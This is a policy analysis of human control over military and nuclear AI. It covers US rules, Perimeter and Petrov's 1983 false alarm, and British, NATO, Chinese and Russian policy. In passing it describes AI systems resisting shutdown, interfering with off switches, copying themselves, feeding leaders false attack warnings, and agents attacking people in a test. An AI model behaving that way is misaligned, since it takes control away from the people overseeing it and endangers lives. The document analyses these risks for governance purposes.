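In June 2026, Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's and its "associated guidance". It did not name the framework that explicitly banned removing the human from the decision to launch nuclear weapons. But the framework was a subsidiary document of Biden's memorandum, so the ban has almost certainly been rescinded too. The public text that replaced it does not mention nuclear weapons.

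Trump's decision to get rid of a whole system of AI rules doesn't show that he wants AI to launch nuclear weapons, and the classified annex may contain a new nuclear rule. The White House also requires AI systems to respect the chain of command, which it defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals". A program isn't an individual, so it probably couldn't be part of that chain. But the definition doesn't specify whether a model may screen nuclear warnings.

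| Text | Warning and assessment | Decision and launch | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Human in the loop for critical actions | Human in the loop for critical actions | Policy statement of the previous administration |
| White House framework, October 2024 | AI must not remove the human from critical actions | AI must not remove the human from critical actions | Rescinded with Biden's memorandum |
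| US-China statement, November 2024 | Not covered | Human control over the decision | Political promise with no verification |
| Fiscal 2025 defence act | No requirement for a human | Positive human action to carry out the decision | Law, in the form of a policy statement |
| Senate bill for fiscal 2027 | Not covered by the nuclear clause | No AI in the decision to launch or detonate | Not yet law |

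Only the two texts from Biden's executive branch extended the human role to warning and assessment. One is no longer in force, and Trump can depart from the other without asking Congress. The public rules are therefore weakest at these steps, where AI is most likely to be used. Less protection is lost at the fourth step, because the 2025 act still applies there and no officer may launch without the president's order anyway.

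### The Senate's ban and Gillibrand's proposal

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023, according to the Arms Control Association. If passed, the ban would be much firmer than the 2025 act, which only describes a principle that AI should not compromise. A president could not cancel the ban with a memorandum, the way Trump cancelled the framework.

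The clause would plainly forbid an American Skynet, but not a program that decides whether 40 dots on a screen are missiles, or one that drafts the list of possible responses. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a wider ban in a separate bill on 2 June. It would also keep AI out of nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt it.

Targeting matters because a president with ten minutes to decide can only choose from attack options that others have prepared. If a model has selected the targets in every option, the president still decides whether to launch, but the model has largely determined which cities would be near the explosions.

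Congress suggested in the 2025 act that AI could reduce the risk of collateral damage by making planning more efficient. A planner who used AI to compare thousands of combinations of warhead and target might find one that destroyed the same base and killed fewer people. Gillibrand's ban would prohibit this unless Congress made an exception for checking plans that people had written.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that AI able to find or track another country's nuclear forces could start an arms race, because that country might fear that too few of its weapons would survive to strike back. A ban on AI in targeting might reduce this fear only slightly, since the other country could not confirm that the United States obeyed it.

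### Perimeter and the false alarm of 1983

The Soviet Union came closer to automating a nuclear launch than the United States is known to have done. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in the mid-1980s. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former Soviet officers and officials, whose accounts differ on some details. In outline, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
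2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shock waves and radiation.
3. The system checked whether its links to the military leadership still worked.
4. If it found explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they decided to go ahead, they fired special rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

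By most accounts, Perimeter's designers considered a version without officers and rejected it. Unlike Skynet, Perimeter therefore kept people in the launch decision, though officers cut off from their commanders and faced with an automated warning of nuclear attack might not have been much of a safeguard. Like the Patriot, the system followed fixed rules, so it could not have turned against its operators.

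Perimeter's defenders argue that it made a mistaken launch less likely. A Soviet leader who saw an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the country would retaliate even if he died. Without it, he might have felt he had to fire before the missiles arrived. This is a good argument, but a country can get the same benefit without automation. Under the 2022 posture review, US forces are meant to survive a first strike, so the United States does not have to rely on launching under attack.

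A government might still want a machine like Perimeter to scare its enemies. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would start a nuclear war over a small ally, but it would have less reason to doubt a threat backed by a machine that nobody can call off. The threat is more effective because humans give up control of the launch, so a country that relied on it would be deliberately giving up the control that the US-China statement promises to keep.

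Fear of deception could also push governments to give AI control of nuclear weapons. In Scientific American's *Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?*, Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, which studied advanced AI for the State Department, said he thought governments were less likely to give AI control of nuclear weapons than of conventional ones. But he agreed that they might do so if they came to believe that machines were better than people at detecting AI-generated misinformation.

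The best-known incident used to argue for keeping a person in the process happened before Perimeter entered service. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow. His report would go to commanders who could advise the Soviet leader to retaliate, though he could not launch anything himself. Tension was high because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

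Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm because he reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and the ground radars showed nothing. He was right; the satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rockets.

Unlike the Patriot crew in 2003, Petrov had some knowledge that did not come from the machine, because he had his own idea of how a real attack would look. But he was also lucky, and he later said that he had not been certain. A different officer on duty that night might have followed procedure and passed the warning on.

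His reasoning would also have failed in November 1979, when data from a training exercise got into the American warning computers and appeared on the screens as a large Soviet attack. An officer who dismissed small attacks and believed big ones would have believed this one. Instead, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Checking the sensors directly is a better safeguard than one man's intuition because a military can write it into a procedure and practise it. It works only if the sensors' original data are available separately from the software that interprets them.

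### Does a person with ten minutes have real control?

Critics of the American promises object that a president could keep all of them and still control very little. Suppose software reports 40 incoming missiles and puts the chance of a real attack at 97%, and the president has eight minutes to decide. He confers with three generals, but the software's assessment is the only information any of them has, and none of them can tell whether the 97% is justified. If the president orders a launch, the decision is legally his, even though the assessment has almost entirely determined it.

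An article in War on the Rocks, a national security site, argues that errors can spread undetected through complex systems and that software can outpace the people supervising it, whether or not a human stays in the loop. Kimball applies the concern about speed to the plans that support a decision. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds little clarity about what states mean when they promise "human control" or a "human-in-the-loop".

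The Patriot crew's decision to fire on the Tornado is a closer parallel to a nuclear launch decision than the strike on the school at Minab, which Agahi cites as a warning about AI assessments that nobody has properly verified.

Software has filtered nuclear warnings for decades, and no president has ever studied raw radar data during an alert. One reply to fears about AI is therefore that it should be compared with the older programs that produced false alarms. AI that screened out false alarms caused by faulty sensors could leave people with fewer alarms to judge. It could also process signals faster, which the Federation of American Scientists lists as a way to give leaders more time. The president would gain control only if the military gave him the minutes saved instead of using them to launch sooner.

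The 2022 review suggests another reply to the critics, which is the strongest and does not depend on AI. According to the review, the most plausible scenarios would allow "time for full deliberation", because American forces can absorb a first attack and still respond. A president who accepts this does not have to trust the 97% and can wait to see whether anything explodes. But the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack, and a president whose advisers warned him that he was about to lose his land-based missiles might find it hard to wait.

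A third reply is that AI could strengthen human control in some tasks, such as controlling access to the weapons. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a use is lower-risk when the stakes are minimal, companies are pursuing the same technology commercially, people have time to review the output and clear criteria for judging it, and operators can isolate a failure and limit the damage. Software that schedules repairs at a missile base would meet most of these conditions, but when software identifies an attack, the stakes are high and people usually have too little time to review the output. The reply is therefore convincing for much of the nuclear system, but not for the use that concerns critics most.

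Both sides could accept that "human in the loop" is too vague to be the whole policy. SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025) recommends working out how much human control is necessary and setting clear red lines. The article in War on the Rocks proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental launch. A numerical limit would be more exact, but hard to choose and harder to check. If each of the nine nuclear-armed countries had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental launch every year, the chance of at least one in fifty years would still be about 4%. By the same statistical rule as for the Patriot's tracks, a single country would need about 30,000 years without an accident to show from experience alone that it met such a limit. For reactors, engineers instead estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. That method is much less reliable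 for a trained model, which nobody can separate into parts in the same way. In the simulated nuclear crises, a model's choices also varied greatly with the set-up.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements between states that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A country could adopt some of these safeguards by itself. It could require two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before anyone advises the president to launch, with data from at least one reaching officers without passing through the AI. It could also plant false warnings in exercises and count how many officers catch them.

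In the defence act for fiscal 2022, before the Pentagon had adopted general-purpose AI models, Congress ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons and their communications and warning systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, from September 2026, argues that every nuclear-armed country urgently needs a new review that takes AI into account. Such a review could also examine rogue behaviour, which the rules about launch decisions do not cover. A hacked or rogue model in the warning system could prompt a launch without having the authority to order one, by showing the president an attack that was not happening.

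## Military AI policy in Britain, NATO, China and Russia

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) commits the ministry to considering "extreme and even existential risks" as AI develops, a commitment absent from the Pentagon's autonomy directive. But the strategy does not explain how such risks might arise, and a page later it describes AI as "not itself a threat", apparently because the danger comes from adversaries who use it. That view leaves little room for an AI takeover, in which the AI itself is the adversary.

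The strategy is more specific about smaller dangers. It warns that AI-enabled forces may behave unexpectedly because somebody designed them to, because several systems interact in an unforeseen way, or because an enemy has hacked or manipulated them. Others will malfunction, especially if armed forces compromise on safety to field them quickly. These warnings cover unintended engagements and loss of control to an outsider. The ministry's remedies are mostly diplomatic, such as codes of conduct and talks with potential adversaries, and place no requirements on engineers.

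### Britain's directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence issued instructions for engineers in November 2024 in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936). The directive never uses the phrase "loss of control", but it covers far more software than the Pentagon's autonomy directive. It applies to programs that suggest courses of action to commanders or plan logistics, and to language models used in personnel work, but not to search engines or low-risk office tools. A hypothetical agent that keeps ordering fuel for a base would fall under the British directive but not the American one.

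The agent's designers would have to define the conditions in which it was meant to work and limit its behaviour, for example by area, time or function. They would have to show that it stayed safe outside those conditions. They would also have to consider failures that spread from one system to the next and "inter-system emergent effects", meaning behaviour that appears only when several systems interact.

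The ministry requires its staff to take a system in service out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. Nobody has to establish first whether the cause was a bug, a hacker or an aim the system acquired by itself. This makes the rule better suited to rogue behaviour than the American definition of incident response, which does not fit the fuel agent well. However, the rule assumes that staff can take the system out of use.

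The same assumption weakens the approval process. Each use of AI gets a risk rating, and the higher the rating, the more senior the person who must approve it. Critical risks go to one of the ministry's two top civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. But the rating depends on the risk that remains if the safeguards are "in place and working as intended". If a team judges that an agent with access to military networks would be a critical risk without an off switch but a moderate one with it, the agent is rated moderate and less senior officials may approve it. This is sensible for a radar, which cannot interfere with its own off switch. But if an agent might do so, the team has assumed away the failure that senior officials would need to consider.

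Protecting a system against hackers can also make it harder for its operators to control. The British directive suggests that future systems may have to be "self-defending and self-monitoring, with minimal manual interference". A network that repels intruders without waiting for an administrator is harder to hijack, but it would also be harder to shut down if it misidentified its administrator as an intruder.

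The British rules on automation bias are more demanding than the Pentagon's. When AI supports an important or risky decision, a relevant expert should check its output further. Teams should identify other sources of the same information, which the Patriot crew lacked in 2003. Training should include unusual cases and help people judge how far they can trust the system. Most of these are recommendations, because the ministry reserves the word "must" for compulsory steps and uses "should" here.

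How closely units follow the directive is uncertain. Its cover note calls it "the aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot comply may adapt the requirements if they assess and manage the added risk. Cockburn and Farrow (2026), in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, examine the practical difficulties of applying it. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the ministry's research laboratory. Still, each of the ministry's major organisations has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, the UK Defence Journal reports, and must send the ministry an annual statement, backed by evidence, that its AI meets the ministry's ethical principles.

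According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, which set the direction for Britain's forces, treats AI and digital warfare as key to making them stronger and safer. The review's plans include a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. Such a web could gradually become an autonomous weapon system, even if none of its drones is autonomous.

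Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for rogue behaviour and found agents attacking real people during a cybersecurity challenge. The institute belongs to the civilian science department, so it is independent of officers who want a system quickly. But this also means that the people who know most about how agents misbehave are not responsible for approving military agents.

### NATO's principle of governability

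NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The principle most closely related to loss of control is governability, which requires that people be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating a system that shows unintended behaviour. The wording closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principle, and neither requires a test of whether a system would resist deactivation.

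Some of the newer software would be difficult to test. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that emergent behaviour in a battlefield management system could corrupt the part that pursues goals, leading to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting. An officer would see only a poor list of targets. The right to deactivate the system would not help until somebody worked out that the system was at fault, rather than bad weather or an enemy decoy.

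NATO also lacks the control over weapons that a single country has. Its members own most of them, and the alliance cannot order a national army to switch off its drones. If an Estonian sensor feeds German software that directs a Polish drone, each country may be able to stop only its own part. Stopping the drone itself would be most useful, but Poland may be the last to learn that the software is faulty.

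NATO's review board for data and AI has been developing a certification standard, which could give members a common measure of reliability. British officers must satisfy themselves that foreign AI meets British policy before using it. When Britain shares its AI with allies, the officers only have to check "as far as possible" that the allies will use it acceptably.

NATO has bought its own version of the Maven Smart System, the dashboard that worries Horowitz because senior commanders may come to depend on it. Automation bias is therefore a more immediate problem for NATO than rogue behaviour. The principle of governability does little to address this bias, because officers have no reason to switch off a system they trust.

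### What China warns of and what it builds

In 2018 China proposed to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons that states discuss weapons defined by five features. The weapons would be lethal and indiscriminate, work without any human control throughout their task, be impossible to stop once started, and learn from their surroundings, developing abilities beyond what people expected. In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these five features unacceptable and said weapons that people control and can suspend at any time were acceptable.

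A weapon that cannot be stopped and teaches itself new abilities is much closer to Skynet than anything in the Pentagon's directive. But China's definition requires all five features, so it covers almost nothing an armed force would want to build. A swarm that picked its own human targets would be acceptable under China's scheme if it complied with the laws of war and had a working stop button. A Harpy, which nobody can recall after launch, would not count as unacceptable because it neither learns nor attacks at random. China can therefore sincerely support a ban on such weapons while giving up very little.

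In its broader and less dramatic 2021 position paper on military AI, China asks states to keep people involved throughout a weapon's life, hold humans ultimately responsible, and avoid using immature technology that could have serious consequences. It also opposes the pursuit of absolute military advantage through AI, a criticism plainly aimed at the United States.

The frankest official Chinese description of an AI takeover is in a civilian document, the AI safety framework that the national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024. Its list of future risks includes AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from humans. A 2025 revision gave more attention to preventing loss of control, in the sense that AI researchers use the phrase. However, the framework is guidance for China's AI industry and does not cover how military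 commanders should respond to a program that copies itself across their networks.

Chinese military writers have also discussed disobedient or faulty machines. In July 2025 *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, published an article warning that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately in war. The article said robots should obey people and be able to stop using excessive force in time. Like the American officers' essays, it made recommendations but was not a military order.

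In 2026, China's defence ministry reportedly warned that the future shown in *The Terminator* could come true if the United States let algorithms decide who lives and dies. The remark is weak evidence that Chinese officers plan for an AI takeover, because a spokesman criticising a rival has good reason to choose a frightening comparison, and taking it from an American film makes the criticism more pointed.

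The systems China is building appear similar to America's. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its forces displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, armed ground robots and large underwater drones. The display doesn't prove that China is breaking its promises, because observers couldn't tell from it how much the software is allowed to decide. Reuters reported more detail that October, based on patents, research papers and procurement records. In one example, university researchers said that a system built on the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. An officer who spent one minute checking each scenario would need about a week without sleep. A commander who used such a system in real operations could keep control in the sense used in China's position paper, because he could suspend it at any time, without knowing whether its advice was sound.

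### The American and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest public account, telling CNBC on 20 November that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He ranked the agreement among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

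Bessent's fuller statement makes two different promises in one sentence. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred name for advanced AI.

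Taken literally and applied to ordinary software, the word "any" would stop a ship's gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile, a capability neither navy is likely to give up. The word "major" rules out much less, because a drone that chooses which truck to hit takes part in only a minor action, even if a thousand other drones do the same. If the second promise is the real one, it would prevent a machine from starting a war but would still allow machines to do most of the fighting.

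Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026) reports that China's account was vaguer, calling for AI to be kept "always under human control", and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. China's phrase is broader than Bessent's in that it isn't limited to military decisions and could include a civilian model that breaks out of a test, but it doesn't commit anyone to a particular action.

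Bessent's agreement on military decisions did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI" (Voice of America, November 2026). Officers in either country who wanted to obey the Shenzhen agreement would therefore have no text to consult. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons could not be verified either, but both countries put it in writing.

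An earlier result of the year's talks, a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, may prove more useful. The United States announced both after a summit in September, according to Axios (September 2026), in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), published three months earlier, had criticized the lack of a stable way for the great powers to notify one another of such incidents. It warned that if officers trusted their models too much, a local clash could look like a strategic signal.

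Suppose a Chinese drone fires on an American ship because its software mistook the ship for a target. Beijing could use the channel to explain the error within minutes and say that it had grounded the other drones of that type. Washington would have to decide whether to believe this, because a government would also blame its software after a deliberate attack. The explanation would be more credible if both sides had practised using the channel for small, embarrassing failures. Either government could also use the channel to warn that a rogue model had spread to the other country's computers. This may be the only military AI problem that neither government could blame on the other's intentions.

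### Russia and the talks in Geneva

Russia's defence ministry adopted a concept for weapons that use AI in 2022. In papers for the UN group, Russian diplomats accept that people must remain responsible and in control. They say a state could ensure this by making its weapons more reliable, limiting their targets, time and area, testing them in realistic conditions, and allowing an operator to step in and deactivate them. These measures resemble the Pentagon's rules and address unintended engagements. But Russia insists that each state should choose its own forms of control, so a government could meet the standard simply by declaring its own controls sufficient.

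Some specialists believe Russia's V2U drone can find and strike targets without an operator. If so, an operator may have no way to deactivate it in flight. Russia could reply that the drone's battery life and search area limit it instead, but nobody outside Russia can check those limits.

Russia has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons for years. When the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, only Belarus and North Korea joined Russia in voting against it. Russia's isolation mattered little in the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, because the convention's 128 member states take decisions by consensus and any one of them can block an agreement.

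UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed to begin them at a week-long conference in November. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a legally binding agreement by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

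The text then grew weaker by stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail:

| Stage of the conference | What states would do by 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly specifying and codifying existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
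| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions |

Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and part of the account comes from corridor talk, such as the report that Russia's delegates had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. It is undisputed that states agreed to two more years of talks with no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed both Russia and the United States, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

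Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines came about that way, and most countries joined it, but the United States, China and Russia did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could discourage sales and make the weapons disreputable, but it would not bind the countries that are building the most of them.

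Even a strong treaty would address only part of the fear. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. Limits on targets, time and area would make unintended engagements rarer, and a ban on weapons that target people would address many people's moral objection. A general-purpose model in a headquarters would probably not be covered unless the treaty included software that chooses targets for other weapons.

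### Does rivalry make armed forces accept less control?

All these governments promise human control, but several also give reasons why they may not be able to keep much of it. Britain's strategy rejects a "race to the bottom", yet it also calls for the ministry to tolerate more risk and to deploy new algorithms faster than its adversaries. It predicts that those adversaries will use AI in ways Britain would find unsafe, and the Fudan analysis makes a similar complaint about America. Both present their own side's haste as a response to its rivals, with the Fudan analysis arguing that one country's faster military use of AI creates "competitive pressure to catch up".

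An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if nobody is reckless. Two rivals can each field a drone swarm now or test it for another year. Fielding a swarm before the rival does lowers a country's chance of defeat by 5 percentage points and raises the rival's by 5. Each untested swarm also adds 2 points to the chance of an accidental war, which would be as bad for each country as a defeat. Whatever its rival does, each country lowers its own total risk by 3 points if it fields its swarm now. If both do so, their advantages cancel out and the chance of an accidental war is 4 points higher.

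The usual reply is that commanders everywhere want weapons they can control. Horowitz's point that armed forces are cautious about unreliable weapons applies to China and Russia as well as the United States. China's Communist Party, which insists on absolute command of the armed forces, should be especially unwilling to own a weapon it could not control. The Soviet Union's apparent decision to keep officers in Perimeter's launch chain also supports this reply.

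But the commanders in the example do want obedience. They hurry because the chance of disobedience is small and defeat looks more likely. The reply works only when the harm a faulty weapon would do to its owner outweighs the advantage of having it early. If the untested swarm had a one in ten chance of destroying its own base, both countries would wait.

Rivalry should therefore have different effects on different kinds of loss of control. It gives an armed force more reason to guard against hackers, because an enemy will exploit any weakness it finds, and to avoid weapons that often hit friendly troops. It does much less to discourage mistakes that harm foreign civilians or start a war by accident, since much of the harm falls on other people. Rogue behaviour is the worst case. It may never appear in a test, so a commander who sincerely wants obedience can believe that he already has it.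 If it led to a takeover, the victims would include every country that had been careful.

Some precautions sacrifice little military advantage, even in an arms race. Britain's strategy proposes sharing good practice on testing and reviewing weapons. A country that did so would benefit if its enemy's swarms became less likely to fire by mistake. It could teach a rival how to test whether a drone obeys a stop order without revealing the signal that stops its own drones.
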